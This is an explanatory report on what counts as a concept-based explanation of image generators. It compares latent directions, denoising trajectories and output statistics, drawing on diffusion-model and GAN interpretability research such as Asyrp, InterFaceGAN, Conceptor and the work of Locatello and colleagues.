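# What counts as a concept-based explanation of a generative model: latent directions, denoising trajectories or output attributes

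## Generative models, concepts and three things one might explain

A concept-based explanation accounts for what a neural network does in terms people use, such as "old", "cartoon" or "indoors", instead of single pixels or single numbers inside the network. Researchers developed the idea for classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return a label. An image generator takes a line of text (the prompt) and some random numbers, and returns a picture. Many researchers now explain generators through concepts too, but they differ over whether such an explanation is about the numbers inside the network, the steps that turn noise into a picture, or the finished pictures.

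Suppose someone types "a photo of a person" and the model generates an image of an old person, though nothing in the prompt specifies age. What counts as an explanation of why the person is old depends on how the model produced the image.

### How a generator makes an image

Two older families of generator make a picture in a single pass. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a vector of random numbers into an image, against a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real or generated. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator always outputs one half. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them.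 *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains that its training objective has one term for reconstruction error and another that keeps the compressed numbers close to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Decoding random numbers drawn from that Gaussian produces a new image. In both families, explaining an attribute such as "old" means explaining what the network does with one random vector.

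Diffusion models work differently, and Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, calls them the driving force behind today's state-of-the-art systems. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems adapt. It begins with a way of ruining images. Take a clean image x_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise ε of the same size:

x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

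The result x_t is the noisy state after t steps, where t runs from 0 to T. As t grows, ᾱ_t shrinks from 1 towards 0. It is the product of the factors α_s = 1 − β_s for all steps s up to t, where β_s is the small noise variance that step s adds. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at t = 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At t = 1000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so x_T is effectively pure noise.

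A neural network, the denoiser, learns to undo this noising. It takes x_t and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t). Each training round picks an image, a step and noise at random, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. This objective doesn't refer to age or to people, so if the network comes to represent either, it does so because that helps to predict noise.

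To generate, one starts from a fresh draw of pure noise x_T and runs a loop from t = T down to t = 1. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise in x_t, and the sampler subtracts a fraction of that estimate, rescales, and adds a little new noise z:

x_{t−1} = (1/√(α_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

Here σ_t sets how much new noise each step adds (none at the last step). The denoising trajectory consists of the states from x_T to x_0 and the denoiser's internal computations at each step.

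One can also look ahead. Solving the noising formula for x_0 and inserting the estimated noise gives the predicted clean image, the denoiser's current estimate of the finished picture:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(ᾱ_t)

When Ho and colleagues followed x̂_0 through the loop, large-scale features appeared first and details last. They also froze a noisy state and completed it several times with different noise. The completions shared only large-scale features when the state was very noisy, and differed only in fine detail when it was nearly clean. Experiments would have to show where "old" falls between those extremes, since it might depend on the shape of a head and a patch of white hair, or on wrinkles.

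The loop doesn't have to add new noise. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that a model with the same training procedure allows a deterministic sampler, which produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. All the randomness then comes from x_T, so the same starting noise and prompt give the same person every time.

### Where the prompt comes in

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual method of feeding text to the denoiser. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. At every denoising step, cross-attention layers inside the denoiser compare each location of the image grid with each of these vectors, compute weights from the comparison, and pass the location a weighted mixture of the text information. The word "person" can therefore affect some regions more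 than others.

Most systems then exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with and without the condition c (for them a class label, in text-to-image systems the prompt) by dropping c at random during training. At every sampling step they run the denoiser twice and combine the results:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

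At w = 0 this is the plain conditional model. Larger values push the image away from what the network would draw without the condition. Some papers, such as *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), write the same rule with a single scale s = 1 + w. Ho and Salimans swept w from 0 to 4 on a model of 128-by-128-pixel images. With 256 sampling steps, the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier labels with confidence, rose from 82 to 421. The FID, a distance between the generated and the real images, improved from 7.27 to 2.43 at w = 0.3 and then worsened to 21.53 at w = 4. Individual pictures became more typical of their class, and the set of pictures became less varied. Ho and Salimans warn that this loss of variety can do harm where the data underrepresent part of the population.

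How often a generator draws old people can depend on w, a sampler setting that is not part of the network's weights. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image systems, treats such a system as a stack of text encoder, denoiser, decoder and guidance, and notes that interpretability research often targets one component in isolation. An explanation that covers only the denoiser might miss the component responsible for how often old people appear.

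### Three meanings of "latent space"

The decoder in that stack is part of an autoencoder, the other half of the design by Rombach and colleagues. Denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation, so they first train the autoencoder to compress images, then run the whole diffusion process on the compressed versions. Compressing each side by a factor of 8 turns a 512-by-512 image into a 64-by-64 grid. The noisy states are then compressed states z_T to z_0, and the decoder turns z_0 into pixels in a single pass at the end.

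That adds another thing people call "latent". *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review from Cardiff University, found that the literature uses the term inconsistently and distinguished three spaces.

| Space | What a point in it is | Name in Lakhani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy states in pixels, x_T to x_0 | A partly denoised picture, as large as the finished one | X-space |
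| Compressed noisy states, z_T to z_0 | A partly denoised picture in the autoencoder's smaller grid | Z-space |
| Activations of the denoiser | The numbers that a layer of the network produces at one step | H-space |

Most denoisers in the research that Lakhani and colleagues surveyed are U-Nets, convolutional networks that narrow towards the middle and then widen again. Researchers have taken special interest in the activations at the narrowest part, the bottleneck. In many papers, "h-space" refers only to these activations, but Lakhani and colleagues use it for activations in general. Newer systems often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which has no such bottleneck.

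The difference between the spaces is practical. Someone who edits x_t changes the picture that the denoiser receives. Someone who edits an activation leaves the current picture alone and changes the noise estimate that the denoiser computes from it. Two papers may each report "a direction for age in latent space" and have found quite different things. (With a GAN the phrase usually means the space of input vectors or a layer close to it, which is a further source of confusion.)

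### What a concept-based explanation is for a classifier

Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field as of mid-2023 in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They say a "concept" can mean an attribute that people define in advance, a cluster of similar samples that the network has formed, a typical training example or part of one, or a piece of a textual description. Only some of these have names, so this report uses "concept" to mean a property that people can name or at least recognise.

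Poeta and colleagues distinguish three types of explanation, with a network that identifies birds as their running example. A *class-concept relation* connects a concept to an output class, either by attributing the label "parrot" to the presence of a beak or by measuring how much beaks matter for that label. A *node-concept association* assigns a concept to a unit inside the network, such as "beak" to a unit that responds to beaks. A *concept visualisation* marks the parts of the input that best represent the concept, such as the pixels of the beak.

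The best-known way to compute a class-concept relation uses the class both to choose which images to test and to supply the score being tested. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the method. For the concept "beak", researchers collect images with and without beaks, record the activations of a chosen layer for each, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector perpendicular to the separating boundary is the concept vector c. For every training image x of class k, they then check whether moving its activation slightly along c would raise the class score f_k(x). The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images for which it would, and researchers compare it with the scores that randomly chosen sets of images give.

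Some evidence suggests that people get more from concept-based explanations than from pixel-level ones. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment with captioned photographs, such as a cab with the word "cab" beneath it. One model relied on the caption and another on the object, and fifty participants had to work out which was which. Only 52% were right when given saliency maps, which highlight important pixels. That is about what guessing would give, whereas participants given TCAV scores were almost always right.

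But a classifier can contain a good beak vector without using it. Poeta and colleagues say the main drawback of methods that explain an already trained network is that they do not guarantee the network uses the concepts. Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation describes what the model actually does, is therefore a problem for classifiers as well as generators.

### Why the definition does not carry over unchanged

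Every method for explaining already trained networks in the survey by Poeta and colleagues addresses classification. A generator has no class score f_k. For a 512 by 512 colour image, it outputs 786,432 pixel values, none of which is a score for "old". Researchers sometimes get such a score by running an age classifier on the finished image, but the explanation then covers the generator and classifier together, including any errors the classifier makes about age.

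The size of the output also changes what a complete explanation would be. For classifiers, Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score, which is the accuracy recoverable from the concept scores alone divided by the accuracy of the full model, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. They illustrate it with a model that combines several yes-or-no features by exclusive-or, so that flipping any one feature flips the answer. The score is 1 when all the features are used as concepts and 0 when one is missing. This works because a classifier outputs a single label, whereas no short list of nameable properties is enough to recover a whole picture. An explanation of a generator therefore has to pick out an aspect of the picture, and usually a contrast as well, such as why a person looks old rather than young, ignoring the clothes and the background.

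Chance also affects what a generator produces. A classifier normally gives the same photograph the same label each time, whereas a generator run ten times on "a photo of a person" produces ten different people. If one of them is old, the correct explanation could be the random noise used to generate that image. How satisfying that explanation is depends on whether anyone can identify what in the noise mattered, and how.

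With 256 steps and guidance, generating one picture takes 512 passes through the denoiser, with the same weights throughout but a different input at each step. A unit that responds to old faces near the end of the loop may respond to something else at the beginning, where there is no face yet. A node-concept association therefore has to specify the step at which it holds. Concept visualisation marks parts of the input, which here is text and noise, so in practice one has to mark regions of the output or of the predicted clean image instead.

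A less obvious problem is circularity. In the bird example, the explanation connects two different things, beaks and parrots. With a generator, "old" is often both the thing being explained and the concept used to explain it. "The model drew an old person because its old-person feature was active" may explain no more than "because the picture was going to be of an old person". It becomes informative if suppressing the feature produces a younger person from the same noise, or if someone can trace what activated it. Interventions, which are deliberate changes to a prompt, an activation or a noisy state, are therefore stronger evidence here than correlations.

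### One question, three kinds of answer

The target of an explanation is what it is about. For the old person, an explanation that targets the internal representation might be that at step 600 the bottleneck activations lay far along a vector that makes faces older, and that moving them back gives a younger face. The unit might be a latent direction like this one, or an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. Some generators are instead built with a layer of named concepts. This explanation locates age in the network but doesn't explain how the activations got there.

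If the target is the generation process, the explanation includes when a concept was determined. Suppose the predicted clean image had no definite age until step 800, when white hair appeared. Suppose also that restarting from the earlier state at step 900 produces people of every age, while restarting from the later state at step 700 produces almost only old people. These results would show when the person's age was determined, but not which part of the denoiser was responsible.

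An answer about the output doesn't require looking inside the network. In an invented example, someone generates 1,000 pictures from the prompt, a person or another model judges each one, and 300 show an old person. Changing "photo" to "portrait" in the prompt raises the number to 450. These results make the old person less surprising and show one way to change the odds, but the mechanism remains unknown.

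All of these could be true of the same picture. They are easy to confuse because each contains the word "old", so it helps to distinguish what is being explained from the terms used to explain it. The same target can be explained in other terms, for example by tracing the old person to the training photographs that most influenced the output, or by mapping which word of the prompt affected which region. Both methods explain the output, but in terms of photographs and words, so neither is concept-based by itself.

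Explanations also differ in scope. Poeta and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's overall behaviour. A generator also has a level in between, the distribution of pictures that one prompt produces. To judge whether a model draws too many or too few old people, one needs to know how often they appear, which a detailed explanation of one picture does not show. Knowing that 30% of the pictures show old people also does little to explain a particular picture. Evidence at one level does not necessarily apply at another. For example, a vector that ages one face may have nothing to do with why the model draws old people that often.

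### How research divides among the targets

The review by Lakhani and colleagues, which selected 81 studies from 1,489 database records, shows where research effort has gone. By their count, 43% of the studies analyse latent spaces, 20% attribute outputs to prompts or training data, 19% examine the dynamics of denoising, 9% analyse outputs as a whole, and 9% do something else. These numbers are approximate. For example, the abstract gives 14 studies of denoising dynamics, while the taxonomy gives 15. The review covers interpretability in general, so by no means all of the 81 studies explain anything through concepts.

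Which kind of explanation ranks first depends on the meaning of "latent", and no single way of counting is the right one. Of the 35 studies in the latent-space category, 20 concern the denoiser's activations and 15 concern noisy states, in pixels or compressed, which are part of the denoising trajectory. Internal representations appear to dominate when all 35 studies are counted together. If the 15 are counted with the studies of denoising dynamics instead, the process accounts for about 37% of the research and the activations for about 25%.

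The figure for outputs is probably too low because Lakhani and colleagues excluded work that treats diffusion as a black box. Their criteria could easily rule out a study that varies prompts and counts how many old people appear in the images, without examining the model's internals. Their searches also ended in March 2025. Diffusion transformers appear only four times in their tally of architectures, against 35 times for the U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion had already switched to a transformer with its third version in 2024.

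## Concepts as directions in a latent space

Most research on the internal representation builds on the claim that a concept is a vector. For a generator g, a point z in one of its internal spaces, and a vector d in the same space, d is a direction for "old" if g(z + a·d) shows an older person than g(z), and the number a sets how much older.

In its weakest form, the claim is only that a small step along d makes the person in one particular picture look older. Researchers usually hope for a much stronger version, in which the same d works for every z, doubling a roughly doubles the effect, directions for different concepts add up, and nothing else in the picture changes. These properties can hold or fail independently, and the last one fails most often.

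### Directions in GANs

Researchers first looked for such vectors in GANs, where z is the random input vector. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, a method that assumes that for any yes-or-no attribute, such as old versus young, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) divides the latent space in two. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, the signed distance of z from it is nᵀz, and moving to z + a·n increases the distance by a. The edit works if people in the generated images look older as this signed distance increases.

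*High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) describes a procedure for finding a concept vector. It generates 500,000 latent vectors with their images and scores every image with an attribute classifier. It then keeps the top 10,000 positive and top 10,000 negative examples and fits a linear classifier to their latent vectors to find the boundary between the two groups. TCAV obtains its concept vectors in almost the same way, but with a generator one can also add the vector to a latent code and see the resulting image. Small steps along the vector barely changed the attribute, while steps large enough to change it usually also changed the person's identity.

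*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Härkönen and colleagues that needs no labels. The method draws many latent vectors at random and computes their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors spread out most. Someone then has to move along each component and see how the picture changes.

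### Editing the bottleneck of a diffusion model

The obvious counterpart to a GAN's z is the starting noise x_T. But adjusting x_T to match a text description distorts the image or makes the wrong edit, as Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, note. They also explain why shifting the denoiser's noise estimate has so little effect. One step of the deterministic sampler is a sum of two terms:

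x_{t−1} = √(ᾱ_{t−1}) · P_t + D_t

Each denoising step computes x_{t−1} = √(ᾱ_{t−1}) · P_t + D_t, where P_t is the predicted clean image and D_t = √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t) adds back the amount of noise that belongs in the next state. Adding a shift Δε to the noise estimate changes the first term by −(√(1 − ᾱ_t)/√(α_t)) · Δε and the second by +√(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · Δε. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, at t = 500, these changes are −0.9648 · Δε and +0.9595 · Δε, so they nearly cancel and the net change is −0.0053 · Δε. Kwon and colleagues avoid the cancellation by applying the shift to P_t alone, a procedure they call the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. At this step, it makes the shift's effect about 180 times larger.

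Near-cancellation within one step doesn't rule out a large overall effect, because small remainders can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Classifier-free guidance, for example, shifts the noise estimate in both terms and changes images a great deal. Haas and colleagues also edited images by shifting both terms, though they found that shifting only one amplified the edits.

The more lasting idea from Kwon and colleagues was to edit the bottleneck activations h_t. They add a vector Δh_t to h_t, and the rest of the U-Net converts it into a change in the noise estimate. The concept comes from CLIP, a separate network that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space. For "smiling", they take the difference between the CLIP vectors of "smiling face" and "face", and train Δh_t so that the CLIP vector of the predicted clean image shifts in the same direction, with a penalty for changing the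 image too much. In practice, a small extra network computes Δh_t from h_t and t. Training it takes 1,000 images and about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, while the diffusion model stays frozen.

Kwon and colleagues report five properties of these vectors:

- The same vector has the same effect on different images.
- Scaling it scales the change, even with a negative factor.
- Adding several vectors combines their effects.
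- The edits do not degrade image quality.
- The vectors are roughly the same at different steps.

The evidence for most of this is example pictures. A smile vector optimised on one face also made other people smile, whereas the corresponding shift in the noise estimate distorted their faces. The average of the vectors from 20 images worked almost as well as the individual vectors, and so did a single constant vector averaged over the editing steps. In addition, 80 participants compared the bottleneck edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for an attribute. They preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 95% of cases for attributes present in the celebrity photographs used for training, 63% for attributes absent from them, and 77% for churches.

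It is less clear that each concept has one vector. The main results use the small network, whose output depends on the image. Kwon and colleagues kept it because the averaged vectors could differ slightly for attributes outside the training data. Each model had also learned only one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches, so the "different images" were all of that kind. The edits seldom changed the overall style or objects at the periphery.

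Kwon and colleagues left latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion to later research. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) used the bottleneck of such a model to guide artistic style, and found that activations for different artists formed clusters that stayed well separated as noise increased.

One edit turned a celebrity into a Neanderthal, which a model trained on celebrity photographs presumably never generates without editing. A direction can therefore exist without explaining any of the model's unedited images. Whether a successful edit is good evidence for an explanation is a separate dispute.

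### Side effects of a labelled direction

Haas and colleagues obtained directions with a simpler calculation that doesn't involve CLIP. They generated faces, let a classifier score each one for 40 attributes, and selected the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images for each attribute. The direction is the average difference between the two groups' bottleneck activations:

d = (1/n) · Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

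A few labelled examples were enough to find a smile direction in the bottleneck. The same calculation on the starting noise x_T needed more than 200 for a similar result.

Such directions carry other attributes along. If most people with glasses in the training photographs are old, the glasses direction will contain some age. Haas and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted part by projection. To keep age out of a glasses direction v₁, they subtract its component along the age direction v₂:

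v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

They extended this to several unwanted attributes at once and used CLIP to measure how much each edit changed five attributes. The table gives the average changes for two of the directions.

| Direction applied | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
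| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after projection | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses direction changed apparent age about twice as much as it changed glasses, although scores for different attributes may not be strictly comparable. Projection helped a lot with age and gender, but it more than doubled the effect of the glasses direction on hats, and the age direction still added glasses almost as much as before. So two vectors can be perpendicular in activation space and still affect the same attributes of the image.

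For the old person, this means that "the activations lay far along the age direction" could be true partly because the person wore glasses.

### Directions found without labels

Haas and colleagues also applied the principal-component method to diffusion models. They generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every denoising step, and computed the principal components separately for each step. Each direction consists of the j-th component from every step. Several of the leading directions changed pose, gender, age or smile, while random vectors of the same length made only minor changes. The method worked best on well-aligned images such as portraits. Directions from models of churches and bedrooms were harder to interpret.

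Principal components mostly capture changes to the whole face. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues looked for the small change to h_t that alters the predicted clean image the most. They found it using the Jacobian J, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with activation j.

A toy case has two activations and two output pixels, one in the hair and one beside the eye. Let the rows of J be (3, 0) and (4, 5). Raising the first activation by 0.1 changes the hair pixel by 0.3 and the eye pixel by 0.4, a total change of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Raising the second activation by 0.1 changes only the eye pixel, by 0.5. Judged one at a time, the activations look equally important. To find the combination with the largest effect, compute JᵀJ, which has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, with these eigenvectors:

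- v₁ = (0.71, 0.71). A step of 0.1 changes the pixels by 0.21 and 0.64, a total of 0.67.
- v₂ = (0.71, −0.71). A step of 0.1 changes the pixels by 0.21 and −0.07, a total of 0.22.

The vectors v₁ and v₂ are the right singular vectors of J, and the square roots of the eigenvalues, 6.7 and 2.2, are its singular values. A real Jacobian is far too large to write down, so Haas and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by JᵀJ and rescales it to length 1. Starting from (1, 0) in the toy case, this gives (0.78, 0.62), then (0.72, 0.70), and soon converges to v₁.

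On real faces, this method produced directions that open and close the eyes or mouth, or raise the eyebrows. Each direction came from a single image but had similar effects on other faces. A mask can restrict the search to one region of the picture. But the method produces k directions at each of T steps, so someone has to look through kT possible edits.

Which direction has the largest effect also depends on how one measures change. If a change beside the eye counts half as much, the second row of J becomes (2, 2.5), and the top direction moves from 45 to 28 degrees from the first axis, even though the network is the same.

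Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, apply the same mathematics one stage earlier. Their Jacobian describes how the noisy state x_t affects the bottleneck activations, so their directions are changes to the noisy picture itself. Ordinary distance between two noisy pictures says little about their content. Park and colleagues therefore measure a small step v in x_t by the length of the change it causes in the bottleneck:

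‖v‖²_pb = vᵀJᵀJv

Mathematicians call this a pullback metric because it carries a measure of distance back from one space to another. With the toy J, v₁ and v₂ both have ordinary length 1, but their pullback lengths are 6.7 and 2.2. The method assumes that ordinary distance is meaningful in the bottleneck. To justify this assumption, Park and colleagues cite the linear behaviour that Kwon and colleagues observed.

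To edit a photograph, the method runs the deterministic sampler backwards to obtain x_T, denoises to a chosen step t, computes the directions there, moves x_t once, and lets the sampler finish. It requires no training. Edits at t = T changed coarse properties such as age or species, and edits at t = 0.6T changed details such as nose colour and facial expression.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a direction found in one image works on another. It did at t = T, but at 0.6T the results were poor, and the sets of leading directions differed more between images. This limits the claim that one vector works everywhere. Kwon and colleagues made their edits early in the denoising loop, where transfer is easiest. Park and colleagues also found that the leading directions changed less from step to step in a model trained on aligned celebrity faces than in one trained on ImageNet, a large, varied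 photograph collection. The stability that Kwon and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to the kind of pictures they used.

Directions found without labels can also have side effects. One that added a beard turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the data. In Stable Diffusion, some directions changed the picture abruptly instead of gradually.

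### Directions among words

A text-to-image model has another space in which to look, since the text encoder assigns a vector to each entry in its vocabulary. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, use these vectors to explain what a prompt means to Stable Diffusion. Their method, Conceptor, replaces the concept's word with an artificial one, a weighted sum of vocabulary entries:

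w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ, with every α at least 0

To find the weights for "nurse", for example, the method generates 100 images of nurses and adds noise to them. A small network assigns a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries. Training adjusts this network so that the frozen denoiser predicts the noise in those images well when the weighted sum of the entries replaces the word. An extra term in the objective favours sums dominated by a few entries, and the final sum keeps only the top 50. Changing one entry's weight moves the prompt along that entry's direction.

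The results are readable and sometimes odd. "Secretary" yielded words including "clerk", "wife" and "girl". A picture of a president contained features of both Trump and Obama, and removing "Trump" left someone who resembled Obama. Lowering the weight of "stork" in "crane" changed the shape of the construction machine, so the bird had been contributing to that shape.

To explain a single picture, Chefer and colleagues remove one word at a time and generate the picture again from the same noise. If CLIP rates the two pictures as nearly identical, they discard the word. For the picture of the old person, this could show whether the model's concept of "person" includes a word such as "elderly" and whether removing that word changes the picture. This would be a more specific explanation than an unnamed vector.

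Across 188 concepts, images from the weighted sums had an FID of 9.8 relative to the original images, compared with 18.2 for the best competing method. Two sets of original images had an FID of 7.1 relative to each other, so there wasn't much room for improvement. When Chefer and colleagues decomposed the U-Net's activations into principal components instead, the components did not look coherent to them. In a user study, 70% of 160 responses favoured Conceptor's descriptions over two alternatives. Repeating the method with other training images and starting values preserved 72–80% of the ten leading words.

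A word's weight is hard to interpret because the word's effect depends on the other words in the sum. For example, "link" produces the video game character of that name when used alone, but adds a solid connection between two sides in the decomposition of "bridge". The method also cannot use a phrase such as "palm tree" as one element.

*SCALEX* (2025) argues more broadly that directions in text space mainly reflect patterns in language and give little insight into the model's internal structure. This criticism applies less to Conceptor than to a simple difference between two text vectors, because the denoiser's errors determine Conceptor's weights. But although Conceptor finds a mixture of words that reproduces the pictures, the denoiser may not build the concept from those words.

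### Letting a language model name a direction

Methods without labels rely on people to name the directions, which *SCALEX* describes as a serious limit on large-scale analysis. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model that can read images. The method moves along a latent direction in equal steps, generates an image at each step, and asks the model to describe the pattern of change in a sentence. It repeats the request several times and computes how similar the answers are. If the average similarity is at least 0.2617, it keeps the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise it outputs "No clear explanation".

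Zhu and colleagues scored GPT-4o's descriptions against those three human annotators wrote for the same pictures. For a diffusion model of celebrity faces, GPT-4o scored 0.11 alone and 18.49 with the full method on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlapping word sequences.

Most of that gain came from information in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues state a generator's assumptions in plain language. For a model with independent latent factors, they tell GPT-4o that two rows of images show the same pattern of change despite other variations. Without this hint the score was 0.19. The hint is useful if the direction isolates one factor, but for a direction like the one that links beards to men, it may lead the language model to name one attribute and ignore the other. Agreement among answers doesn't rule out this error, since the same model may make the same mistake every time. The threshold of 0.2617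 came from the evaluation datasets, where it best matched the annotators' judgement of which changes had a clear pattern.

### Can outputs reveal the right axes?

This assumes that a model has meaningful directions to find. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a limit on what anyone can learn about these directions from outputs. In the simplest case, let z follow a standard Gaussian distribution, let R be any rotation, and define a second generator ĝ(y) = g(Rᵀy), which undoes the rotation before generating an output.

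1. The rotated vector y = Rz has covariance RRᵀ = I, so it follows the same Gaussian distribution as z.
2. ĝ(Rz) = g(RᵀRz) = g(z), so ĝ produces every image with the same probability as g.

If the first coordinate in g sets age and the second sets glasses, then with a rotation of 45 degrees, each coordinate of ĝ changes both. The two generators produce old people with glasses equally often, and no number of sample pictures would reveal which generator made them. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues covers more than rotations. For any distribution of z with at least two independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to mix the coordinates completely without changing that distribution.

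They also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no apparent way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

The argument is decisive against learning the true factors from pictures alone. It has much less force against someone who studies an existing generator. That person has g itself, with its weights and activations, and can ask which vector makes its faces older. Rotation doesn't remove the answer. If d ages faces in g, then Rd ages them in ĝ by the same amount:

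ĝ(Rz + a·Rd) = g(z + a·d)

A model's individual coordinates need not correspond to concepts. Finding a direction with labels doesn't require them to, since the labels determine what to look for.

Finding directions without labels requires some other assumption, and Locatello and colleagues stress that structure in models and data can make the task feasible. Principal component analysis assumes that the directions of greatest variation are meaningful, while Jacobian methods assume this of the directions that change the picture most. Both depend on scale. For example, if the next layer is linear, multiplying an activation by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the network's pictures unchanged but changes its principal components. Such methods have had empirical success in finding age and pose in models of faces, but their weaker results on churches and bedrooms suggest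 that the assumptions suit some data better than others.

### Is there a latent space to search?

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, argues that the idea of a latent space comes from GANs and variational autoencoders and fits diffusion models poorly. People expect four things of such a space: every point gives a sensible picture, nearby points give similar pictures, distances match perceived similarity, and moving through the space noticeably changes the output. A GAN can meet all four expectations with a single compact vector per picture.

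Schaerf finds no part of a diffusion model that works as a latent space. The starting noise always yields a sensible picture, but small changes to it soon produce an unrelated one. The text vectors strongly affect the result, but the midpoint between the vectors for a dog and for an astronomer on a horse produces the interior of a room. The denoiser's activations differ at every step and form a grid of vectors tied to places in the picture. In a U-Net, skip connections also carry information directly from early layers to late ones, bypassing the bottleneck.

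Schaerf generated two images in parallel and, at every denoising step, inserted the activations of one into the other, one layer at a time. Some layers controlled structure, others content, and others surface details and colour. The locations of these layers varied between models. The most important layers were the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, but the late encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Layers had the same three roles in transformer-based models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

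Haas and colleagues had seen something similar when they swapped all the bottleneck activations between two face images. High-level properties such as gender transferred between the images, but the backgrounds did not.

Schaerf probably underrates the starting noise, x_T. With a deterministic sampler, it determines everything the prompt leaves open, including the person's age. Haas and colleagues also found a smile direction there, though only by using several hundred labelled faces. So the noise holds the whole image in a form that is hard to steer, while the easily steered bottleneck holds only part of it.

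The objection changes what the experiments with directions can explain, but it doesn't refute them. An age direction can be a property of the model in a GAN, whereas in a diffusion model it belongs to one layer over some range of steps and may miss influences on the image that don't pass through that layer during those steps.

### What has replaced the early methods

For editing, newer work has overtaken the straight-line additions of 2022 and 2023. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, identify a fault in adding a vector to the bottleneck, namely that it changes the overall size of the activations:

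‖h + λΔh‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ⟨h, Δh⟩ + λ²‖Δh‖²

Even a step perpendicular to the bottleneck activations h makes them larger. If h has length 10 and the step has length 5, the result has length 11.2. In a U-Net, the size of the bottleneck activations correlates with the size of the signals in the skip connections, and earlier work by Jeong, Kwon and Uh found that disturbing this relation produces visible flaws. At least for large edits, this contradicts the early claim that edits in the bottleneck do not harm quality.

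Sun and colleagues move along the surface of a sphere instead, which keeps the length constant. They take the concepts from a GAN. For each training photograph, the GAN generates a reconstruction and a version with one attribute changed. The U-Net processes both with the same added noise, and the arc between the two sets of bottleneck activations is the training target for a network that predicts the movement for each image and step. Sun and colleagues report better image quality and fewer unwanted changes than the methods they compared. This does not make the method a better explanation, because the attributes come from the GAN, and the diffusion model may not separate them in the same way.

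Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025) find directions with less computation. In *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing*, they compute the directions from the network's weights, as eigenvectors of its self-attention matrices, without generating any images. They report 60% less editing time than existing methods.

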